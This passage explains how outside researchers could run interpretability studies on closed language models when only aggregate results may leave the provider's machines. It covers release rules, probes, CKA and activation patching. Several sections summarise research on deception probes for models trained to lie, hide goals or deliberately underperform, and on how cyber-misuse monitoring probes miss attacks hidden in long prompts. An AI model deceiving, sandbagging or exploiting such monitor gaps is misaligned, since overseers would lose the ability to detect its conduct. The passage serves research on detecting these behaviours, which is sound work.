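Even good rules for single releases do not cover sequences of releases. In 2022, researchers in Munich and Bonn showed that an analyst could reconstruct individual records through a series of requests that DataSHIELD allowed. DataSHIELD's *Vulnerability in federated analysis software* attributes the leak to deliberate misuse of covariance information. In response, *Statement* (Avraam, Burton and colleagues, 2022) explained that the software's thresholds are meant to stop disclosure in a single step. A single step that discloses a record looks like any legitimate request, so the software has to block it in advance. A longer attack leaves a pattern in the logs that the data holder can look for, and access agreements forbid such attacks. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data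 Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* reports no known malicious attack of this kind but acknowledges that protection rests mainly on organisational safeguards and controlled releases, with no formal guarantee against the worst case.

### When the secret is the model

These rules protect the person whom a row of data describes. The more people an average includes, the less each person affects it and the less it reveals about any of them. The same reasoning applies fully when a researcher's prompts come from users' conversations or the provider's training data.

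A minimum count of prompts gives only partial protection when the researcher wrote the prompts and the model itself must stay secret. The model is the same for every prompt, so averaging over more prompts does not hide it. In a model of width 8,192, a mean activation has 8,192 coordinates whether it covers ten prompts or a million, and the mean over a million measures the model more accurately. No minimum count can hide the model's width, its number of layers or the typical direction of its activations.

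A minimum count still prevents the release of individual pairs of prompts and activations, which a competitor could use to train a copy. Subtracting one summary from another and using duplicate prompts are as much of a problem here as with patient data. But the provider also has to limit how many numbers leave and how precise they are, both within each job and across all of a researcher's jobs. Tlaie and Farrell treat this as a question of "output privacy", since someone could work backwards from summarised results to details of the model. The provider can also add noise, set a query budget and check for researchers who pool their results.

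Some health rules are also too strict for this purpose. DataSHIELD's *Disclosure control* explains that a regression with too many parameters can reveal the data it was fitted to, so DataSHIELD limits the parameters to about a third of the number of people, or at most 330 for 1,000 people. A linear probe has a weight for each of the 8,192 coordinates and would need almost 25,000 statements to satisfy this rule. The truth experiment had 1,500 training statements, enough for 495 weights. If only the probe's accuracy leaves the provider's machines, the rule is unnecessary because nobody outside sees the weights.

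Lists of top examples show the mismatch most clearly. A researcher might ask for the 10 prompts, out of 10,000, that score highest on a probe. An aggregate-only rule forbids this list because it consists of results on single prompts, even though it contains only about 111 bits of information. The same rule allows a mean activation, which contains about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per coordinate. For a provider worried about someone copying the model, the list is a much smaller release. Thousands of lists would add up to a larger one, but a limit on the total would prevent that.

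### Which analyses need only averages

Theoretical work on machine learning helps show how much a researcher can learn from averages. *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (Kearns, 1998) studies a learner that is not allowed to see individual examples. The learner can only submit a yes-or-no test and a tolerance, and it receives the fraction of examples that pass, correct to within that tolerance. In the truth experiment, a query might be "In what fraction of statements is coordinate 7 positive and the statement false?", with a tolerance of 0.01. The test must be reasonably quick to compute, and the tolerance cannot be extremely small. Each query can depend on the answers to earlier ones.

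Kearns studied learning from mislabeled data rather than secrecy, but his results suggest that the restriction limits learning surprisingly little. Almost every kind of rule then known to be efficiently learnable from individual examples could also be learned from these queries.

The main exception is parity. Suppose each example is a string of 40 random bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of positions is odd. The subset is easy to find from individual examples, because each one gives an equation about it, and somewhat more than 40 equations are usually enough to solve for it. The problem becomes infeasible when only averages are available, because a guess that is wrong about a single position agrees with the labels half the time, just like a guess that is wrong about all of them. The learner therefore can't tell whether it is getting closer, and there are about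 a trillion subsets to try.

Chu, Kim and colleagues (2006), in *Map-Reduce for Machine Learning on Multicore*, turned the idea into a practical method for splitting work across processors. They showed that any algorithm that fits Kearns's model can be written in "summation form", as a set of sums over the data. Each processor adds up its share, and the computer combines the totals to get an exact result. They did this for ten common algorithms, including logistic regression, k-means clustering, principal component analysis and the training of a small neural network.

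A least-squares probe is a simple case. Let xᵢ be the activation for statement i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The probe is a list of weights θ, chosen to minimise the average of (θᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)² over the statements. Multiplying out the square gives

average error = θᵀAθ − 2θᵀb + 1

where A is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ and b is the average of xᵢyᵢ. The final 1 is the average of yᵢ², which is always 1. At the minimum the slope is zero, so Aθ = b and

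θ = A⁻¹b

The probe depends on the training set only through two averages, A and b. If half the statements are true, b is half the difference between the mean activation of the true statements and that of the false ones. A is closely related to the covariance matrix and has the same number of distinct entries. With fewer than 8,192 statements, A has no inverse, and the usual fix is to add a small constant to each diagonal entry. The probe's accuracy is a third average, the fraction of test statements for which θᵀx has the right sign.

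Even when an algorithm needs only averages, those averages may be too large to release. In this example, A has 33.6 million distinct numbers, so a sensible provider would keep both A and b on its machines and release only the accuracy.

An analysis can work under an aggregate-only rule if its conclusion depends on a modest number of averages, the researcher can choose each next step using the averages already released, and nobody needs to read individual cases.

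The truth probe meets all three conditions. The researcher could get one accuracy for each tenth of the model's depth, choose the best depth, and then ask for separate accuracies on negated statements and on statements about geography. A comparison that needed the full table of inner products outside the provider's machines would fail the first condition. Parity fails the second because no released average helps the researcher choose the next query.

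The third condition causes the most trouble in practice. Looking through the probe's 30 errors for an unexpected pattern would violate it. So would reading a list of top examples, which researchers use to guess what a part of the model responds to. Averages can recover part of such a list. A few queries about the fraction of prompts above various scores would locate the tenth-highest score, but they would not identify the prompt that received it.

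### What the code can do before anything leaves

Kearns's learner has no access to individual examples, but the researcher's code runs beside the model and can read all of them. It could collect the parity examples, solve the equations and report the hidden subset, which is a short answer based on the whole dataset. The limits on statistical queries apply to what the researcher learns between jobs, not to the computation within a job. Tlaie and Farrell call access "de facto white-box" if it lets an outsider run any process on a model without copying its parameters.

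Training a probe on the provider's machines greatly reduces the number of releases a project needs. Kearns proved that, for some data, the number of queries needed to learn a classifier grows almost in proportion to the classifier's complexity. For a linear probe on 8,192 coordinates, the bound is in the hundreds, ignoring constant factors. A researcher who built the probe elsewhere from released averages would therefore need many releases instead of one.

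The code can also use earlier results to choose later steps. A single job could test every layer, pick the one where the probe works best, patch that layer's activations and release only the average effect. The job can also use methods that do not fit the summation form. Chu and colleagues had to avoid training methods that update the weights after every example, because these are hard to split across processors, but a remote job can use them.

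However, the researcher must be able to write the decision down in advance. "Pick the layer with the highest accuracy" is easy to program, but "look at the errors and see whether anything seems odd" is hard to express in ordinary code. Longer automatic jobs also give the researcher fewer chances to notice a mistake. If a bug makes the code pick the wrong layer, the final effect size may still look plausible.

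### Scrambled activations

As a middle option, a provider might release individual activations after scrambling their coordinates. It could multiply each activation by a secret rotation Q, or just shuffle the coordinates.

This would be very useful to the researcher because rotation preserves lengths, distances and inner products. For any probe direction w, the score w·x equals (Qw)·(Qx), so Qw gives exactly the same scores in the scrambled space. The researcher could train the truth probe on their own computers, then find and read the 30 errors. They would lose the meaning of individual coordinates, and could not compare a direction with one published for the original model unless the provider converted it. They could still send a direction back for use in a later job if the rotation stayed the same.

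Florencio and Barton conclude that obfuscation obscures the fine detail of a model's computation but leaves the broad outline intact. They shuffled the numbers that identify GPT-2's tokens, trained a new model of the same design from scratch on 10 billion tokens, and compared it with the standard GPT-2-small on the task about John and Mary, using activation patching on eight prompts. In both models, the crucial information moved from the second "John" to the end of the sentence. In the standard model this happened mostly between layers 6 and 8. In the new model the effects were more spread out, later layers were still changing the result, and the two helpful heads in layer 9 no longer had a consistent effect under patching.

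The experiment does not really support that conclusion, because the two models came from separate training runs on different data. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and a new model starts with random values for every token, so shuffling the labels should not affect what it learns. The differences between the models could easily come from the data or the random starting point. There is no reason to expect a particular head to serve the same function in two separately trained models. The study also had a different aim. Florencio and Barton wanted to hide users' prompts from the company running the model, whereas here the provider wants to hide the model from someone who already knows the prompts.

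Scrambling a finished model is a simpler case, and mathematics settles most of it. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on the fact that one can rotate a model's internal coordinates and adjust its weights so that the output stays the same. If a layer multiplies the activation x by weights W, the rotated model has activation Qx and weights WQᵀ, and

WQᵀ × Qx = Wx

The layer's next step therefore receives the same numbers as before, and a matching change to the output weights returns the result to the rotated coordinates. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that a whole block of attention and feed-forward layers can run on rotated activations with identical attention scores, so patching a head would have exactly the same effect in the original and rotated versions.

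The argument depends on how the model rescales its activations between steps. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by a measure of its length, and rotation does not change length. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction, so an arbitrary rotation no longer works. But *SliceGPT* gives a way to convert LayerNorm models to RMSNorm. Shuffling the coordinates does not change their average, and *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows that a common type of transformer block with LayerNorm still works when its coordinates and weights are shuffled together.

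Scrambling therefore offers the provider little protection. Rotated activations are the real activations of another model that gives identical answers, and a competitor who wants to copy the model's behaviour can copy either version. They also contain the same information as the full table of inner products, since each can be computed from the other up to a rotation. Shuffling hides even less, because every original value is still visible in a different place. Rotating a model's weights doesn't reliably disguise where it came from either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained independently, which still works after one of them has been rotated. A provider that regards raw activations as secret should apply the same release rules to scrambled ones.

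## Probes and comparisons of representations

Probing studies are well suited to settings where only summaries may leave, because their main result, the accuracy of a small classifier, is already a summary. It is harder to tell from summaries what a probe detects, since one that separates true from false statements with 91 per cent accuracy might be responding to their topic or length.

### What a probing study produces

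As in the truth experiment, the job fits a probe on part of the labelled data and then scores the prompts it held back. For an activation x, a linear probe calculates

score = w·x + b

where w has one weight per coordinate and b is a constant. A threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

| Output | Size | Can it leave under an aggregate-only rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or AUROC | One number | Yes |
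| Calibration in ten bins | About 20 numbers | Yes, if every bin has enough prompts |
| Probe weights | 8,192 numbers in a model of that width | Yes, but a careful provider would refuse |
| Scores | One per prompt or token | No |
| Misclassified prompts | A list of single cases | No |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. It does not depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration measures how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, about 80 per cent of the statements that a well-calibrated probe rates 80 per cent likely to be false should be false. Releasing the full ROC curve needs more care than releasing the AUROC, because each step in the curve corresponds to one test prompt. The job can instead release the detection rate at a few fixed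 false-alarm rates.

Some probes' weights depend only on averages over the training set, but they still form a direction in the model's own coordinates. To check whether a truth probe and a deception probe use the same direction, a researcher can have the job keep both sets of weights and release the cosine of the angle between them.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Beam, Reflection AI's 501-billion-parameter model. The probe detects 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. The paper also plots the probe's score over 19 consecutive tokens of one harmful request, where it rises from near zero until it triggers an alert. A rule that allows only aggregate statistics to be released would permit the percentage but block the plot.

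### Margins of error and worn-out test sets

An accuracy of 91 per cent on 1,000 test prompts has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, from the usual formula for 95 per cent confidence:

1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 ÷ 1,000) = 0.018

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 statements, each reworded ten times, the true margin could be about three times as wide. Researchers usually account for this by repeatedly resampling whole groups of related prompts, which requires the result for every prompt. A remote researcher would have the job do the resampling and release the two ends of the interval.

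Choosing the layer with the highest measured accuracy adds another error. Suppose that probes at all 40 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 91 per cent. Their measured accuracies will vary by chance, and if the errors were independent, the best layer would score about 93 per cent on average. Probes at neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real overestimate is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of prompts and measuring its accuracy on a fresh set.

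*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the choice of probe can matter. On ten deception datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset using its own results raised the average to 0.797. Some of this extra gain is real, because different kinds of deception seem to need different probes. The probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45 per cent of the time, against about 6 per cent by chance. But 0.797 is an upper limit that should not be expected on new data.

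A researcher can overfit to a test set even if they only ever see accuracies. Suppose a researcher submits 100 classifiers, each of which gives fixed, random answers to 1,000 test prompts. About half will score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. The researcher reverses the answers of the rest and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined classifier will score about 60 per cent on that test set, about six standard errors above chance, but 50 per cent on new prompts. A researcher who keeps every change that raised the last score and drops every change that lowered it is unintentionally doing something similar.

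Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout" in 2015 to slow this down. The researcher can access the held-out data only through a program, which calculates each result on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out result with random noise added and counts the query toward a fixed limit. Remote execution suits this method because a provider may already add noise and limit queries to protect its model. A simpler option is to reserve a second test set for the project's final job.

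### Controls that return a few numbers

A flexible enough probe can memorise its training data, so high accuracy may reflect the probe's capacity more than the model's activations. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In the truth experiment, the researcher could give every city a random label, A or B, and train the same kind of probe to predict the label of the city in each statement. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each city's label. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the real accuracy and the control accuracy "selectivity". A truth probe at 91 per cent is much more convincing if the control probe scores 55 per cent than if it scores 88. Shuffling the labels of individual statements would not test for this, because one statement's random label cannot be used to predict another's.

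Voita and Titov's 2020 method measures how easily a probe learns the property. It treats the 1,500 training labels as a message to someone who already has the activations. Without a probe, each label takes one bit to send. With a probe, a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. A confident correct prediction at 0.9 therefore takes 0.15 bits, and a confident mistake at 0.01 takes 6.6. The sender transmits a small batch at one bit per label, trains a probe on it, uses the probe to encode the next batch, and retrains as the data grow. The total number of bits, called the description length, is low if the probe learned the property from few examples. Two probes with the same final accuracy can have very different description lengths.

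The most demanding control is to test a probe on a new dataset. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes for user intent on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The best design averaged an AUROC of 0.918 on unfamiliar data, compared with 0.998 on familiar data. The paper concludes that the probes had learned a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a much steeper fall, from 99.2 to 33.1 per cent accuracy, for a probe that detects malicious requests in a small Gemma model. A remote researcher can run all of these controls if they supply enough datasets.

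### What access, data and compute buy

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much an auditor gains from seeing inside a model. One of their three tasks was lie detection in Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the user asked whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

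For each model, they trained small neural networks as probes and varied the access to the model, the amount of data and the compute. Access began with the text of the reply, then added a summary of the token probabilities, then hidden layers one at a time, starting near the output. Data ranged from 100 to 3,000 transcripts, and compute from about 1,200 to 30,000 probe parameters. They ran every combination 64 times. All transcripts about a given statement went into the same set, either training or test, so the probe could not score well by remembering statements.

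Access to hidden layers mattered most, but nearly all of the benefit came from the first one. That layer added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each later one added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them. Extra data did not fully replace access, since 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave 0.90, slightly less than the 0.92 from 100 transcripts with one layer. Using 3,000 transcripts with hidden-layer access gave 0.98. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 when data were plentiful. Mistral was an exception, because deeper layers kept raising the AUROC and more data could make up for missing layers.

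These are averages, except in Goyal and colleagues' contour plots, which show the best of the 64 runs. The best run was chosen using the test set, so the plots are somewhat optimistic. The text-only results are a useful control, since a probe given only Gemma's replies reached 0.91 and full access added just 0.08.

The gains mostly disappeared on other kinds of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More training data often made the transfer slightly worse, probably because the probe fit more closely to the one kind of lie in its training data. That kind came with an instruction to lie, so the probe may partly have detected the instruction.

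"Access" in this study means what the probe can compute on. The probe needed hidden states to reach 0.98, but every figure above is a summary that someone could have obtained by remote execution. The results suggest that a provider could give outsiders most of the benefit for this task by letting their code read one late layer.

### Reading the errors of deception probes

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe. As Natarajan and colleagues describe it, the training data pair the same factual sentence with an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to distinguish the two instructions. It ignores the last five tokens so that it cannot rely on whether the sentence turned out to be true. It scored above 0.96 AUROC in tests such as one in which a model conceals insider trading.

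In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-ran the published code and found that it set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the accompanying paper described averaging over each reply first. With the threshold corrected, one of the headline results, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test, fell from 96 to 73.2 per cent. A researcher with access only to summaries could have found this error by checking the code and running it again.

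Scores alone were also enough to show that some probes transfer poorly to models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 such models and used the models' written reasoning to verify that they held the beliefs they denied. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight. The Goldowsky-Dill method scored 0.85 on models that had only been told to lie, but 0.52, almost chance, on the models trained to lie.

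Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results with larger probes and about 153,000 training transcripts, which they balanced for length so that a probe could not rely on it. On five of eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. However, access to internals added little on this task, since comparing the model's own probabilities of admitting and denying a lie did about as well across the eight models, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

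One of the eight models, trained to underperform at maths, scored only 0.63. This could mean that the probe failed or that the model did not believe it had the goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues used activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations in words, and concluded that the second explanation was more likely. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the prompt, the score rose to 0.93. A remote researcher could repeat the test with the added example, but could not receive the oracles' answers, because they concern single cases.

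Other discoveries came from reading individual replies. On one dataset, the standard probe's AUROC was 0.374, which means that it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The AUROC was enough to show that something was wrong, but the possible explanations came from the examples. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe had flagged as deceptive a reply in which the model, playing a Boeing spokesperson, truthfully answered an awkward question about the 737 MAX. They suggest that the probe may flag honesty where a role calls for lying. They also saw it flag a lot of harmless fiction.

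Reading transcripts can also cast doubt on the labels, on which every score depends. Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of lies and honest replies, includes questions that a model may answer wrongly to avoid helping someone do harm. Cooney and colleagues used another model to review the Llama transcripts in this set, and it disputed the supposedly correct answer in 34 per cent of the cases labelled as lies and 13 per cent of those labelled honest. Goyal and colleagues' probes fell to 0.49 on the same kind of lie in Llama. Bad labels probably explain only part of that fall, because a perfect lie detector would still score about 0.77 even if every disputed label were wrong.

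*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that when a prompt asks a model to play a deceptive character, it is unclear whether the model is trying to deceive anyone or just following instructions, which makes some labels doubtful. The paper uses individual transcripts to make this case. A remote researcher could often read such transcripts too, since providers already sell text outputs through their ordinary interfaces, but would not have the probe's score for each reply.

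### Error rates by subgroup

A researcher can label groups of prompts in advance and ask for the error rate in each group instead of reading the errors. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this for two of the Goldowsky-Dill probes. They wrote honest examples that resemble deception, including open sarcasm, an actor reciting a deceptive line and a translator translating one. The probes often wrongly flagged these as deceptive. This kind of test produces a short list of error rates, which could pass a release check.

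A probe with a low overall error can still fail badly on one kind of input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. One design had an overall error of 3.53 per cent but missed 87.88 per cent of attacks placed in very long prompts. This failure barely affected the overall error, which weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The probe was trained only on short prompts. A version that took the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens missed 3.03 per cent of the attacks in very long prompts.

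*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found a similar problem with a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. When the probe and a separate text classifier were each set to refuse 0.1 per cent of general conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Both companies published summaries of closed models' internals that outsiders could not have obtained themselves, so providers do not always treat such numbers as secret.

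Results for subgroups are less reliable than results for the whole test set. If only 100 of the 1,000 test prompts contain a negation, an accuracy of 91 per cent on them has a margin of error of 5.6 points. Among 20 subgroups, one will on average look unusual at the 95 per cent level by chance. The job could search for the worst subgroup using properties that are easy to compute, such as length, language or the presence of "not". The researcher would then need to confirm the finding on new prompts.

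The main limitation is that researchers have to think of a group before they can label it. Length and fiction are obvious candidates, and labelling fiction would have revealed that false alarm without anyone reading anything. But few people would have thought to label "honest answers by a character whose job is to lie" before seeing the Boeing case.

### Comparing whole representations

A probe tests for one property. To compare how two models or two layers represent a whole set of prompts, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y hold the two sets of activations, with one row per prompt and the mean of each column subtracted. Then

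CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ means squaring every entry of the matrix, adding the squares and taking the square root. The top of the fraction is large when coordinates in X vary together with coordinates in Y, and the bottom scales the result to between 0 and 1. The two models can have different widths. Rotating either set of activations, or multiplying it by a constant, does not change the result.

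CKA works well with remote execution because the researcher can upload an open model's activations, the job can compare them with the closed model's, and only the score needs to leave. Releasing a large table of scores is riskier. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) takes 11 points in each layer and compares every pair of points across the whole model. For an 80-layer model, that would produce 386,760 scores, and the size of the table would reveal the number of layers.

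A single CKA score can also mislead, because unrelated data can score high. For two sets of unrelated random numbers, CKA is roughly p ÷ (n + p), where p is the width of both sets and n is the number of prompts. At a width of 8,192, that is 0.45 with 10,000 prompts and 0.89 with 1,000. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the bias is usually smaller, but a researcher who sees only "0.89" cannot tell how much of it is bias. The job should therefore shuffle the prompts in one set, calculate CKA again and release both numbers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares 14 models, uses this kind of permutation test. It also compares each prompt's five nearest neighbours in the two models. The lists of neighbours are per-example outputs, but their average overlap is a summary statistic.

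*Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that even a sound CKA score does not identify which features two models share. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) therefore combines CKA with other measures, including activation patching, to study how a system prompt changes a model's computation.

### A few huge activations

In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the others. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in every model it examined, including models from the Llama, Mistral, Phi and Falcon families. They tend to occur at fixed positions, especially the first token, and can dominate an average.

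*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over each text's tokens and measured the cosine similarity between pairs of words. Nearly every pair scored about 1.000, including random pairs, because one early token dominated the average. Leaving out the first position fixed the problem. Without the random pairs, a score of 1.000 for two synonyms might have looked like a discovery. A remote researcher could include the same control.

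Estimates of dimension are just as fragile. Researchers use these to describe how many directions a model's activations really occupy. A common one, the participation ratio, is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the answer is 100. Now suppose that all 8,192 coordinates are independent with a variance of 1, so that the answer is 8,192. Add 1,000 to a single coordinate on 1 per cent of the tokens, and the estimate falls to 3.3. If a second model has a similar spike on the same tokens, the CKA between the two exceeds 0.999, even if everything else in both is random.

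Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, count the directions in a model's activations that carry information about deception. They train a deception probe, remove its direction from the activations, train another and repeat. They found about 20 such directions in one small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. This count should be less sensitive to huge coordinates, because one that has nothing to do with deception should not add to it.

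For the other measures, the job can leave out the first token or cap extreme values. It can also rescale each coordinate to the same variance, but CKA is then no longer invariant to rotation. Comparing distance rankings or nearest neighbours limits the influence of any one value. The researcher can spot a dominant coordinate by its share of the total variance, which is 55 per cent in the example above.

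The provider should release that share without saying which coordinate it belongs to, since the coordinate could hint at the model's origin. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* infers that Mixtral-8x7B may have been built from Mistral-7B because the huge activations are in coordinate 2070 in both models.

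## Patching, ablation and the search for circuits

A probe can show that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test this, researchers change the activations and measure the effect on the output. They usually report the average change over many prompts, so most of this work fits an aggregate-only rule. But opposite effects can cancel out in an average, and researchers have often relied on examples to understand what a component does.

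### Swapping one activation

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the method is also called causal tracing, resample ablation and interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The researcher runs both prompts, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about which city to name.

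The size of the shift depends on a chosen output measure. Most studies use logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens. Let m be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Then

normalised effect = (m with patch − m on Colosseum) ÷ (m on Eiffel Tower − m on Colosseum)

Suppose m is 4 on the Eiffel Tower prompt and −3 on the Colosseum prompt, and a patch at layer 15 raises the Colosseum value to 0.5. That is a rise of 3.5 across a gap of 7, so the effect is 3.5 ÷ 7 = 0.5, and the patch moved the model halfway from "Rome" to "Paris". An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means a complete switch.

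One pair of prompts provides little evidence about landmarks in general. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) defines the target of most circuit studies as the expected effect over a distribution of prompt pairs, which researchers estimate with an average. A remote job can calculate the effect for each pair and release only that average, and researchers still get the full standard result.

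The prompt pairs take work to prepare. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, calls them the practical bottleneck that has kept researchers on a few familiar tasks. The two prompts in a pair should split into the same number of tokens. A remote job can count the pairs that meet this requirement and discard the rest.

### Ablation, paths and gradients

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what stops working. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but later layers may depend on its usual value, so zeroing it can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a set of reference prompts, which removes only what varies between those prompts. Resample ablation substitutes the output from one other prompt, which makes it a form of patching. The substituted values can all stay on the provider's machines.

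Changing an attention head's output affects everything after it, so ordinary patching cannot show whether the head acts on the answer directly or through later heads. Path patching changes only what one component sends to certain others. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so the code can subtract the head's normal output from the chosen receiver's input and add the head's output from the other prompt. Every other component still receives the head's normal output.

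Testing every connection this way is slow. GPT-2-small has about 32,000 connections between its heads and feed-forward networks. Méloux and colleagues estimate that testing each connection takes two runs of the model per prompt pair, or 6.4 million runs in total for 100 pairs.

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the rate at which m changes when an activation changes slightly:

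estimated effect = (activation on other prompt − normal activation) · gradient of m

The estimate takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many connections the model has. It assumes that m changes linearly, which is often wrong. For example, a head that puts 99.9 per cent of its attention on one token barely responds to a small change, though a large change might redirect it completely. Integrated gradients, a more accurate version, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. Both versions need a provider willing to calculate gradients, which software built for serving text normally does not do.

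### How researchers found the indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit in a language model explains how GPT-2-small chooses between two names to complete a sentence. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from 15 templates. A typical one mentions Mary and John going to the store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit minus the other name's (the logit difference) averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

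They worked backwards from the output, first path-patching each head's direct connection to it, using activations from a matching sentence with three unrelated names. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer) lowered the average difference sharply, so these heads normally help. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

These averages identified the important heads but did not show how they worked. To find out, Wang and colleagues examined attention patterns, the weights that a head at one token gives to the earlier tokens. At the end of the sentence, the three helpful heads gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. In a test of the heads' learned weights, each reproduced a given name among its top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Wang and colleagues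 called the three heads name movers.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from "John". These heads attend mostly to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first. They depend on earlier heads, which Wang and colleagues divided into two groups by their attention patterns. At the second "John", one group attends to the first "John" and the other attends to the token after the first "John". The second pattern was already known from induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

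| Step | Evidence | Driven by |
|---|---|---|
| Find the heads that matter | Average change in the logit difference | Summaries |
| Guess what a head does | Attention patterns | Examples, or averages over labelled words |
| Test the guess | Copying rates, correlations, further patching | Summaries |
| Test the whole circuit | Average logit difference with other heads ablated | Summaries |

The published attention figures are also averages, but producing them required knowing which words to average over. The templates make this easy because they fix the role of every word. A remote job could average the whole attention map for each template, and heavy attention to the token after the first "John" would stand out even if nobody expected it. In ordinary text, a word's position doesn't determine its role, so the same average would mean very little. A researcher would want to look at attention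 on individual prompts, which an aggregate-only rule forbids.

Some surprises came from averages alone. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. When they ablated everything outside the circuit, it kept 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit was still missing something important.

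They also used the circuit to predict a mistake. Since the model detects which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John. An outsider could run this kind of check through a closed model's text interface.

### Automating the search

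The manual process became a program in Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection in place and works back from the output:

1. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt.
2. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, averaged over the prompts. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.
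3. If the divergence has grown by less than a set threshold, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise it puts the connection back.
4. It moves to the next connection.

The researcher then measures the remaining circuit's faithfulness and may repeat the search with a different threshold or dataset. One test used prompts like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2-small completes with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the indirect-object task, it tended to miss the heads that make the right answer less likely. Its results also depended heavily on the settings.

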